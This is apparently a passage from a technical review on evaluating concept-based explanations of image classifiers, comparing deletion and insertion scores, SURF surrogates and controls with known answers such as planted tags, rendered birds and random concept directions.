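1. Pass images of one class through the network up to the chosen layer, and write their representations as the rows of a table $A$.
2. Factor the table into $A \approx UW$. Each row of $W$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept an image contains.
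3. Rank the concepts by importance.
4. Set the top concept's amounts to zero in every image and at every position.
5. Rebuild the representations from the edited amounts, run the remaining layers and record the accuracy. Then set the second concept to zero as well, and continue down the ranking.

Suppose the representation of a police van is roughly

$$3\,w_{\text{logo}} + 2\,w_{\text{wheel}} + w_{\text{asphalt}} .$$

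After the logo is deleted, the remaining layers receive $2\,w_{\text{wheel}} + w_{\text{asphalt}}$. For insertion, all the amounts start at zero and the experimenter restores them in order of importance.

CRAFT's own deletion test works the same way, but Kumar and Ahuja point out that it records the class score instead of the accuracy. CRAFT also ranks its concepts by similar edits, in which Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's amounts by a random factor between 0 and 1. If $Y$ is the output computed from the rebuilt representation, a concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

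$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid m_{-i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $m_{-i}$ stands for the factors of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ can change. Setting a concept to zero is an extreme case of these edits, so a ranking by Sobol indices has an advantage in a deletion test over one by TCAV, which uses only tiny steps.

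### C-Del and C-Ins

Let $d_k$ be the accuracy after deleting the top $k$ of $r$ concepts, and $s_k$ the accuracy after inserting them. *FACE* defines the deletion score as

$$\text{C-Del} = \frac{1}{r+1} \sum_{k=1}^{r} (d_0 - d_k)$$

and the insertion score as

$$\text{C-Ins} = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{s_{k-1} + s_k}{2} .$$

C-Del is the area over the deletion curve and C-Ins is the area under the insertion curve, so higher is better for both.

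Neither score normally reaches 1. If deleting a single concept ruins every prediction, C-Del is $r/(r+1)$, or 0.962 with 25 concepts. If inserting a single concept restores every prediction, C-Ins is $1 - 1/(2r)$, or 0.98 with 25 concepts. The insertion curve still starts at zero because the network makes the same, usually wrong, prediction for every empty representation.

If accuracy starts at 100%, images are still classified correctly at an average of $r - (r+1)\,\text{C-Del}$ of the $r$ deletion steps.

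### FACE against CRAFT and ICE

Ordinary factorisation looks for the $U$ and $W$ that reproduce $A$ as closely as possible, whether or not the classifier uses what they reproduce. FACE adds a penalty for changing the predictions. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \lVert A - UW \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ computed from the original representation and $q_j$ the probability computed from the rebuilt one. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

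The main comparison used ResNet-34 and 10,000 correctly classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class and five runs. The last column converts C-Del into deletion steps, assuming that accuracy starts at 100%.

| Method | C-Ins | C-Del | Steps still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 12.4 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 5.4 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 1.8 |

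FACE is clearly ahead on deletion, but all three methods are within 0.08 of the maximum on insertion. The paper also gives ACE scores of 0.691 and 0.510. It doesn't explain how representations were rebuilt for ACE, which produces clusters instead of amounts.

A low C-Del can come from poor rebuilding as well as a poor choice of concepts. In another experiment, the classifier recognised only 40% of CRAFT's rebuilt "train" images before any deletion, although it had recognised all the originals. C-Del can't exceed 0.385 for such a class, however well the method ranks its concepts.

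A high C-Del can also mean that one or two directions contain most of the evidence for the class. *FACE* measures how unevenly importance is spread, on a scale from 0 (all concepts equally important) towards 1 (one concept has all the importance). FACE scores 0.895, CRAFT 0.835 and ICE 0.537, the same order as for C-Del. The researchers count this concentration as an advantage because short explanations are easier to read. But a poor concept, such as a direction that combines the logo, the lettering and the paintwork, would also produce a steep drop.

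It is unclear how much of FACE's lead comes from the penalty. The researchers report that a small penalty improves both scores. However, when they varied $\lambda$ on ImageNet, the penalty never visibly reduced the divergence it is meant to reduce. The divergence was 0.302 at every value of $\lambda$ from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$ and higher at every larger value they list. For a later experiment on the number of concepts, they chose $10^{-5}$, a value at which the penalty had made no measurable difference.

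The starting values of $U$ and $W$ strongly affect C-Del. For the class "Golf", C-Del was 0.39 with random starting values and 0.92 with values from a matrix decomposition of the data. This difference is larger than the one between FACE and ICE in the main comparison. Running FACE with $\lambda = 0$ and the same starting values would show how much the penalty contributes.

The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the absolute differences between the original and rebuilt probabilities add up to at most the square root of twice the divergence. This bound applies to the reconstruction with all 25 concepts in place, so it doesn't cover the predictions that C-Del measures after a deletion.

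None of these scores involves people. The researchers list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and acknowledge that the penalty may change how understandable the concepts are. For the class "gray hair" in a celebrity portrait dataset, CRAFT's top concept shows hair, while FACE's shows facial features. The researchers interpret this as a discovery about the classifier, but without an intruder or naming test, it is unclear whether people see those image pieces as one concept.

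### When every method gets the same score

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on photographs of the retina. Their own method, LAD, chooses names before finding directions. A language model generates 25 phrases for each class, such as "bright exudate flecks". BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, then scores how well each phrase fits each part of each photograph. LAD uses these scores as the amounts $U$, so it only has to find the directions $W$.

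The classifier was a DenseNet-121 that sorted the photographs into four diseases and "normal". Its average per-class accuracy was 75.5%. The scores are averages over the four diseases.

| Method | C-Ins | C-Del |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.980 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.980 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.980 | 0.455 |

The paper doesn't give a formula for either score, but 0.980 is exactly the highest C-Ins score that FACE's formula allows with 25 concepts. If Akash and colleagues used that formula, the first concept alone restored the right prediction for almost every photograph, regardless of which method supplied the concept.

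At this level, C-Ins can no longer show which method has better concepts or a better ranking. It also can't show how many concepts the classifier needs, because the count can't go below one. The test was probably too easy because each method looks for concepts only in images of one class. Most of the directions they find may favour that class, and adding even a small amount of one to an otherwise empty representation can be enough to make the class the top prediction. Inserting the concepts in random order would test this. If the lowest-ranked concept also restores the prediction, the insertion score contains no information about the ranking.

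LAD's C-Del is also close to its maximum of 0.962, so deleting just one of the 25 concepts left at most about 20% of the photographs correctly classified. Either the classifier depends heavily on a single named sign of disease, or LAD's top direction contains much more than its name suggests.

The maximum also matters when experimenters compare different numbers of concepts. Akash and colleagues ran LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34 and reported that faithfulness improves steadily as the number of concepts grows. The table adds the maximum scores under FACE's formulas.

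| Concepts per class | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Ins | 0.941 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Maximum C-Ins | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| C-Del | 0.860 | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Maximum C-Del | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

C-Ins rises by 0.051 and its maximum by 0.045, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the formula. C-Del improves by 0.096, only slightly more than the 0.081 rise in its maximum. Experimenters should therefore compare methods only at the same number of concepts, or report the accuracy after one, two and five deletions.

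### High insertion with low deletion

On photographs of skin lesions, LAD again had a C-Ins of 0.980, but its C-Del was only 0.418, though still higher than CRAFT's 0.366 and FACE's 0.254. Most of LAD's concepts marked the border of the lesion or the skin around it. Akash and colleagues suggest that deleting these concepts leaves the evidence inside the lesion untouched.

This explanation doesn't fit a test that, like FACE's, rebuilds the representation from the 25 concepts alone. Such a test removes all other evidence before the first deletion, so only lower-ranked concepts could keep the prediction correct. Redundancy among the concepts is therefore a more likely cause. If their test instead subtracted concepts from the original representation, evidence outside the 25 concepts could explain the result.

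The skin images also show that a concept's name may not match what people see. For example, LAD's concept "fluid filled" formed a ring around the lesion instead of covering it. Akash and colleagues don't report testing the names with people.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, C-Ins was 0.98 and C-Del was 0.02. This network makes its prediction from a class token, an extra list of numbers that it computes alongside the lists for the image patches. LAD edited only the patches at a late layer, when the class token already held most of the information needed for the prediction. The researchers therefore don't consider the deletion score comparable with those of other networks. The insertion score has the same problem, because if the class token also stayed in place during insertion, accuracy would have been about 98% before the researchers inserted anything, and a flat curve at 98% has an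 area of 0.98.

### Right concepts against shuffled ones

In a concept bottleneck model, the predicted class depends only on the scores of named concepts, so an experimenter can edit those scores without factoring or rebuilding anything. The model in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* computes one list of concept scores for an image and another for each class name, then chooses the class whose list best matches the image's. It counts only the five concepts that contribute most to each match.

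The researchers raised the score of each concept labelled as present in a test image by half of a fairly high typical score. For comparison, they repeated the edit with shuffled labels, which raised the same number of concepts per image, but the wrong ones. CUB is the collection of bird photographs.

| Accuracy | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Labelled concepts raised | 87.06% | 83.16% |
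| Shuffled concepts raised | 81.08% | 53.54% |

On ImageNet, the edit corrected 41% of the errors and turned 2.7% of the correct predictions into errors. Raising the wrong concepts had almost no effect, so the improvement doesn't come from editing alone. On CUB, raising the wrong concepts lowered accuracy by 23 points. Bird species differ in few details, so it makes sense that arbitrary edits do more damage there.

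The labels may have revealed the correct class. An object detector labelled the training images, searching each one only for concepts on a list made for its class. If the researchers labelled the test images in the same way, raising the labelled concepts meant raising concepts chosen for the correct class. Shuffling would remove both this hint and the meaning of the concepts, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A detector that searches every image for the concepts of all classes would avoid this problem.

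### Why zero may not mean absence

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness for two reasons. One is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Setting a concept's amount to zero should remove all of it and leave the other concepts unchanged, but usually nothing guarantees either.

Deletion is hard to define when concept directions overlap. Suppose the cosine between the directions for "logo" and "lettering" is 0.6, and an image contains one unit of each. The representation then extends 1.6 units in the logo's direction. Setting the logo's coefficient to zero still leaves 0.6 units in that direction, because the lettering contributes them. Whether this counts as deleting the logo is debatable.

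Zero can also be an unusual value. If every photograph of a class contains at least two units of some concept, an image with none of it is an extreme case. This is less of a problem for sparse autoencoders, since most of their features are zero for most inputs. A more accurate method is to replace the concept's value with its values in other images and average the results, but Kumar and Ahuja note that this takes a lot of computation.

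Their other reason is that editing may create a representation the network never produces. As with unnatural images, the network's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real photographs. They cite research in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Deletion methods that probe the model with such inputs could miss that dependence.

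The force of this argument depends on the layer. In FACE's test with ResNet-34, the remaining layers only average over positions and apply one linear layer. If $u_c$ is the average amount of concept $c$ in an image, $w_c$ its direction and $f_i$ the list of weights for class $i$, deleting the concept lowers the score of the class by exactly

$$u_c \,(w_c \cdot f_i) .$$

A linear layer applies the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so its output can't change erratically. The objection about unfamiliar inputs is much stronger at earlier layers, where many nonlinear steps separate the edit from the output. At the last layer, the objection is only that the edited representation may correspond to an image that couldn't exist.

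### SURF, a test without edits

Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), which tries to compute the network's output from the explanation without changing the representation. They argue that the surrogate should be simple because it stands for the mental arithmetic a reader would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. An explanation tells readers little if they need another neural network for that step.

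Let $c_{i,k}(h)$ be the amount of concept $k$ that the explanation of class $i$ finds in the representation $h$, and let $\alpha_{i,k}$ be the importance score of that concept. SURF's surrogate predicts the class score as

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(h) .$$

The network's own scores are $y_i$. With $N$ images and $C$ classes, the score error is

$$\mathrm{SURF}_{\mathrm{MAE}} = \frac{1}{NC} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left| y_{n,i} - \hat{y}_{n,i} \right| .$$

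SURF also converts both sets of scores into probabilities, $p$ and $\hat{p}$, and calculates the probability error

$$\mathrm{SURF}_{\mathrm{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \left| p_{n,i} - \hat{p}_{n,i} \right| ,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. If the network gives "police van" a probability of 0.9 and "ambulance" 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error for this image is 0.3. Both errors count all classes, so a surrogate can't do well by getting only the winning class right.

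### The check with random explanations

To compare SURF with earlier measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 categories of photographs in Caltech-101. In the perfect explanation, each class had one concept, whose direction and importance came from the network's weights for that class. They made a second explanation by replacing the importance scores with random numbers, and a third by randomising the directions too.

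ICE's measure rebuilds the representation from the concept amounts and runs the last layer on it. Concept-Shap's measure rebuilds the representation with a small trained network of about a million parameters. The table shows how often each surrogate chose the same class as the original network, averaged over ten runs.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Everything random |
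|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Shap's measure | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Concept-Shap's measure scores the random explanation as far more faithful than the perfect one. ICE's measure doesn't use importance scores, so it can't detect when they are random. With SURF, agreement on the top class barely falls when the importance scores become random, but the probability error rises from 0 to 0.862.

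SURF could hardly have failed with the perfect explanation, because its surrogate is then equivalent to the network's last layer. The 9% is also weaker evidence against Concept-Shap's design than it seems. Apart from a constant, the amounts in the perfect explanation are the class scores divided by fixed numbers, so a well-trained network could recover the predictions from them. The training probably failed, perhaps because the initial learning rate of 0.1 was high. The result still illustrates why trained surrogates are risky, since they may succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

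Kumar and Ahuja left deletion measures out of this check, having already dismissed them as unreliable, so it is unknown whether deletion would have passed. Random importance scores would at least affect the result, because they change the order in which concepts are deleted. The perfect explanation would need several concepts per class, since a single concept can be deleted in only one order. If a deletion measure scored a random explanation as highly as a good one, that would be much better evidence of unreliability than the theoretical argument is.

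### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same network. Each explanation had five concepts per class, or 505 in total for the sparse autoencoder, which doesn't assign its concepts to classes. CDISCO finds its directions with singular value decomposition.

| Method | Probability error | Score error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
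| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| Concept-Shap | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567). Its error varies widely between networks, so 0.195 isn't a fixed property of the method.

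Part of the error may come from how SURF uses the importance scores. It multiplies each score by a concept amount and treats the sum as a class score. But CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance and ICE's are TCAV scores, which are shares of images, and neither kind is meant to be a multiplier. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importance from the network's weights, so those scores are the multipliers the surrogate requires.

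CRAFT's large probability error looks like a problem of scale. The completely random explanation has an error of 0.883, probably because its scores are so small that all 101 classes get nearly the same probability. CRAFT's error is almost identical, yet its surrogate picks the right class 90.6% of the time. Multiplying all of CRAFT's scores by one suitable number could make the probabilities much more accurate without changing the explanation. It wouldn't fix the surrogate's ranking of the classes, which has a correlation of only 0.068 with the network's ranking. The sparse autoencoder's correlation is also modest, at 0.366.

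SURF also tests most of these methods on a task they weren't designed for. It uses the explanation of "police van" to predict the police van score of every image, including photographs of other things, although the method drew its concepts only from police van images. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main reason for the errors. Such errors matter more to a reader who wants to know why the network preferred one class to another than to one who only wants to know which parts of a police van affect its score.

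The benchmark results partly match the deletion tests of HU-MCD and MCD. HU-MCD had the smaller error with few concepts, but MCD had the smaller error with more. Deletion and SURF rank CRAFT and ICE differently. CRAFT had a much higher C-Del in *FACE*, while ICE had the lower probability error in the benchmark. The networks and photographs differ, so only a study that applies both measures to the same explanations could show which disagreements are real.

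### What only an edit can show

SURF covers only the final linear layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave earlier layers to future work. The final layer's calculation is a weighted sum, which is easy to write down. It is harder to explain how the earlier layers turn pixels into the representation. Deletion can start from an earlier layer, though Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deletion is strongest there.

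A surrogate, like a person, can predict the network's output correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the network's score for "basketball" is $2t$, where $t$ is the amount of "court" in a representation, and the amount $j$ of "jersey" equals $t$ in every photograph. An explanation that gives the score as $2j$ then has a SURF error of zero, although the network doesn't use $j$. Setting $j$ to zero exposes the mistake, because the score doesn't change.

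That edit creates a representation with a court and no jersey, which the network has never produced. To separate a cause from something that always accompanies it, an experimenter has to break the link between them, which means departing from ordinary inputs. Replacing the jersey with the most plausible value given the court would keep the representation realistic, but that value is a jersey, so the edit would delete nothing. Experimenters therefore needn't stop editing because the representations are unfamiliar, but they have reason to measure how much harm edits do in general, for instance by making changes of the same size in random directions, as in the controls for concept transfer.

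Deletion also measures only how replacing one direction's amounts with a particular value, such as zero, affects the layers that follow. A large effect from deleting the "logo" direction doesn't show that logos in the photographs caused it, because the same direction may also respond to blue paint. To test whether the direction responds to logos, researchers have to change the photograph and check whether the direction's amount changes too.

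## Controls with known answers

Nobody knows in advance what a large classifier relies on, so a surprising test result may be due to the classifier or to a fault in the test. An experimenter can tell these apart by first running the test on a case with a known answer. Kumar and Ahuja did this with randomised explanations, and Jedryszek and Crook did it with features that clearly stood for one amino acid. Experimenters can also plant a clue in the training data, build scenes whose parts can be removed cleanly, or use a network that has learned nothing.

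### Planted signals

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks trained with photographs that had captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. They then ran the networks on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions did badly, so this test gave them an independent measure of what TCAV should find.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, used a simpler clue, the letter U or Z pasted into the top-left corner of photographs of cars and planes. A car got a Z with probability $p$ and a U otherwise, while a plane got a U with probability $p$ and a Z otherwise. They trained one small network for each of three values of $p$.

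| $p$ | Cars tagged U | Planes tagged U | What a U should mean for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Evidence for |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | Evidence against |

The researchers compared their method, U-ACE, with TCAV and two methods derived from concept bottleneck models, O-CBM and Y-CBM. Each method ranked 12 concepts: the two tags, seven concepts related to cars and three related to planes. U-ACE and other methods correctly gave the U less importance for "car" as $p$ increased.

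This test is easier to pass than it seems, because Piratla and colleagues calculated the importance scores on photographs tagged in the same way as the training photographs. When $p$ is 0, every car in those photographs has a U, so a method that only measured which tag goes with which class would pass even if the network ignored the tags. Using the same evenly tagged photographs for all three networks would prevent this, because the tag would then be unrelated to the class and any importance it received would have to come from the network.

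The value of $p$ also determines how informative the tag is, which is different from how much the network uses it. At $p = 0$, both the tag and the car identify the class, so the network could rely on either. Kim and colleagues' check without captions helps show which one it uses, as would a test on photographs with the wrong tag.

### Irrelevant concepts

An experimenter can also add concepts that should get no importance. Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 animal names to the 12 concepts for cars and planes. U-ACE kept the original concepts near the top, while O-CBM and Y-CBM ranked them lower as the list grew.

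A long list causes trouble because an irrelevant concept's score is zero only on average. Suppose the one relevant concept has a score of 1, and the scores of $n$ irrelevant concepts vary independently around 0 with standard deviation $s$. The relevant concept stays in first place with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{n},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ is 0.5, this probability is 98% with one irrelevant concept, 79% with 10 and 32% with 50. U-ACE counteracts the noise by shrinking uncertain scores. In a simplified linear case, it gives concept $k$ an importance of about

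$$\frac{u_k \cdot w}{\lVert u_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \sigma_k^2},$$

where $u_k$ is the concept's average direction, $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty about that direction, $w$ is the list of weights that produces the output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the shrinking. A ranking of thousands of SAE features needs this kind of control even more than a ranking of 12 concepts.

In another experiment, Piratla and colleagues used a network that sorts plain-coloured images into two classes, with red and green in one and blue and white in the other. They supplied only concepts that cover one colour from each class. None of these concepts helps to tell the classes apart, so each should get an importance of zero.

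| Method | Blue or red | Red or blue | Blue or green | Green or blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-ACE | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| O-CBM | −1.9 | −1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Y-CBM | 21.9 | −75.4 | −23.1 | −1.4 |

Y-CBM gives opposite signs to "red or blue" and "blue or red", which mean the same thing. Rewording a concept and comparing the scores is therefore a useful check for any method that takes concepts as text, and it doesn't require training a special network.

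A concept works as a negative control only if it is irrelevant. For the same coloured images, Piratla and colleagues also added the names of fruits, including strawberry, lime and blueberry. A red image may well match "strawberry", so a high score for that concept isn't clearly a mistake. Animal names are safer controls for images of cars and planes.

Some clues occur in real data without anyone planting them. Piratla and colleagues picked 40 ImageNet classes for which annotators had already identified an incidental clue, such as a door for "doormat", and had each method rank 2,020 words. The clue was among the top 50 words for 36 classes with U-ACE, 31 with O-CBM and 29 with Y-CBM. Fifty random words would include it for about one of the 40 classes. This count doesn't penalise false alarms, and O-CBM and Y-CBM also ranked many nonsensical words highly. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge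 that they have only anecdotal evidence about false alarms.

### Parts that come off cleanly

Deleting a bird's beak from a photograph leaves a hole that has to be filled. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds and rendering the same scene again without the beak.

Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. These make 2,592 combinations, and 50 of them, drawn at random, are the classes. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

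A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds, so the training images include birds with missing parts. If such a bird fits several classes, the training treats all of them as correct. Unlike in ROAR, experimenters explain the same network they trained on the edited images, so they can't use the method on an existing classifier such as Inception-V3.

Hesse and colleagues estimate the true importance of a part by removing it and recording how much the class score falls. They check whether these drops correlate with the explanation's importance scores. Other checks, similar to concept insertion and deletion, test whether keeping only the parts that an explanation marks as important preserves the prediction, and whether removing them changes it.

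They also compare the marked parts with the sets of parts that are enough to identify the class. If $P_n$ is the set of parts marked in image $n$, and $S_{n,1}, S_{n,2}, \dots$ are the sufficient sets for its class, the score over $N$ images is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_i \frac{|P_n \cap S_{n,i}|}{|S_{n,i}|} .$$

An explanation that marks all five parts automatically gets a perfect score of 1, so Hesse and colleagues also check that explanations don't mark irrelevant parts. They measure how often the network ignores background objects, because an explanation that highlights the whole image would be correct for a network that responds to the whole image.

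Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that estimating each part's importance separately is a simplification. It matters because the birds' parts are highly redundant. In a random draw of 50 classes, a bird without its tail still fits only one class in about 86% of cases, and a bird without its beak in about 94%. A perfect classifier would be as certain about these birds as about complete ones, so removing one part would suggest that the part doesn't matter. Yet the tail and wings alone identify about 40% of the classes. Even in a fully controlled scene, experimenters have to remove several parts together to measure importance correctly.

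An experimenter could also use FunnyBirds to measure the side effects of a fill. They could cover the beak with grey in one copy of an image, render another copy without the beak, and compare how far the class score falls in each. Since the network was trained on birds without beaks but not on grey patches, the difference between the two drops would mostly be due to the patch.

A test that works on rendered birds may fail on photographs, where parts blend into each other and nobody has a complete list of them. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed, so the researchers kept the simpler version.

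### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has random weights, so an explanation of it shouldn't reveal any learned concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which found that some heatmap methods produce similar maps for a trained network and a randomised one. Such maps reveal little about what the trained network has learned.

Intruder and naming tests need the same control, because even an untrained network can yield coherent concepts. Two image segments of asphalt have similar pixels, and random weights usually turn similar inputs into similar representations. ACE could therefore find a coherent asphalt cluster in an untrained network. People would easily spot an intruder in that cluster, but the cluster's coherence would come from the photographs.

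An experimenter can measure this effect by running the method again on a copy of the network with random weights, then mixing the concepts from both networks in one intruder test. Suppose judges find the intruder in 80% of trials for the trained network and 65% for the random one. Only the 15-point difference can be attributed to training. This difference should be largest for concepts whose images have little in common pixel by pixel, such as wheels seen from different angles.

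### Random concepts in a trained network

Another control keeps the trained network but replaces its concepts with random directions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to models that compute scores for named concepts, such as "striped", from an existing network's representations and feed only these scores to a newly trained classifier. High accuracy is supposed to show that the concepts work.

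On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose as the researchers added more random directions. Models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with random ones. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean anything.

Random directions work because each one yields a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and enough weighted sums reveal the numbers themselves. Suppose a representation depends on two unknown amounts, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two random directions give the scores $2z_1 + z_2 = 8$ and $z_1 - z_2 = 1$. The only solution is $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 2$. More generally, if the representations vary along only $m$ dimensions, $m$ random scores are almost always enough to recover a representation $a$ exactly:

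$$a = U (PU)^{+} c .$$

Here $c$ is the list of scores, the rows of $P$ are the random directions, the columns of $U$ span the $m$ dimensions, and $^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which solves the equations. The new classifier can learn to reverse the scrambling and then do what the original network did.

### Accuracy that hides misaligned concepts

To check whether concept scores mean what their names suggest, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of synthetic images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept scores are right but can't adapt to scores that mean something else.

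| How the model learned its concepts | Concept scores correct | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
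| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every model looks nearly perfect with a trained classifier, but with the fixed rule, the model that learned from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for named things, barely beats the 2.8% accuracy expected from random guessing among the 36 classes. A trained classifier can compensate for a misleading name. If the score called "red" rises for triangles, the classifier learns to use it as a triangle score, but a person reading the explanation will think the colour matters.

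The 85% accuracy of Grounding DINO's concept scores is also misleading. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image. A model that nearly always answers "absent" is therefore mostly right, but it gives the fixed rule almost no information. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting concepts that were present. Reporting accuracy separately for present and absent concepts would reveal this.

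Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't cancel out. For example, if the labelling software labels every image of water as containing a boat, the model learns a "boat" concept that responds to water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting systematic errors by correlating the mistakes in the labels with the network's activations.

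Grounding DINO has the lowest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so the researchers prefer Grounding DINO on this measure. But the fixed rule ranks the three in the opposite order. The correlation alone isn't enough to choose a labelling method, because it captures only one way labels can fail and the differences between the three are tiny.

Their measure for concepts learned from a different set of images did better. They train a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images and calculate

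$$d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier makes no mistakes. Across pairs of the four image sets they tested, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual error in the concept scores. Since it doesn't require concept labels for the task images, experimenters can also use it when they have no known answers.

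### Results for single concepts

An average over concepts can hide large differences between them. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) examined three concepts separately in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They used ten photographs from each of four collections. MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, each gave a response for every concept.

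The researchers divided each photograph into about seven segments and blacked out 50 combinations of them. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how strongly a combination affects the concept's region and how much the model's response changes. A high score means the response follows the visible evidence.

| | HRF | APTOS | ODIR | IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
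| MedSAM, vessels | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, lesions | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, vessels | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, optic disc | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Qwen2.5-VL scored highest on vessels in all four collections, and its correlations for the other two concepts were never statistically significant. MedSAM did best on lesions in three collections. One overall score per model would therefore mislead anyone relying on a particular concept.

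The vessel scores may partly reflect how much of the photograph was blacked out. Vessels run across the whole retina, so almost any blacked-out segment covers some of them. An experimenter could check this by correlating the model's response with the total blacked-out area. The study also doesn't test whether a diagnosis depends on any of the concepts, because neither model was classifying diseases.

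Some of the paper's numbers are also doubtful. MedSAM's scores for the optic disc have a standard deviation of zero in three collections, which would mean that all ten photographs gave the same correlation. Several values in the paper's attribution accuracy table are identical to values in its surrogate fidelity table, probably because someone copied them by mistake. The differences between concepts are plausible, but the exact values need to be replicated.

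Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs, which shouldn't change the explanation. They measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, where 1 means identical. For MedSAM's optic disc on IDRiD, the overlap was 0.98 with the date but only 0.45 with the logo, so passing with one kind of mark doesn't guarantee passing with another. An explanation that never changes would also score 1, so this control needs a second one in which the explanation should change, such as covering the optic disc.

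### Coherent or not, used or not

Once an experimenter has checked both kinds of test, the results for a concept can combine in four ways:

| Do people see one thing? | Does the prediction depend on it? | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The logo on a police van | Edit the logo in new photographs and check that the concept's amount and the prediction both change |
| Yes | No | The asphalt under the van | Delete it together with possible substitutes before calling it unused |
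| No | Yes | A random direction in a concept bottleneck | Try to split it into clearer concepts and show it to specialists |
| No | No | A cluster of leftover segments | Leave it out, but report how many such clusters there were |

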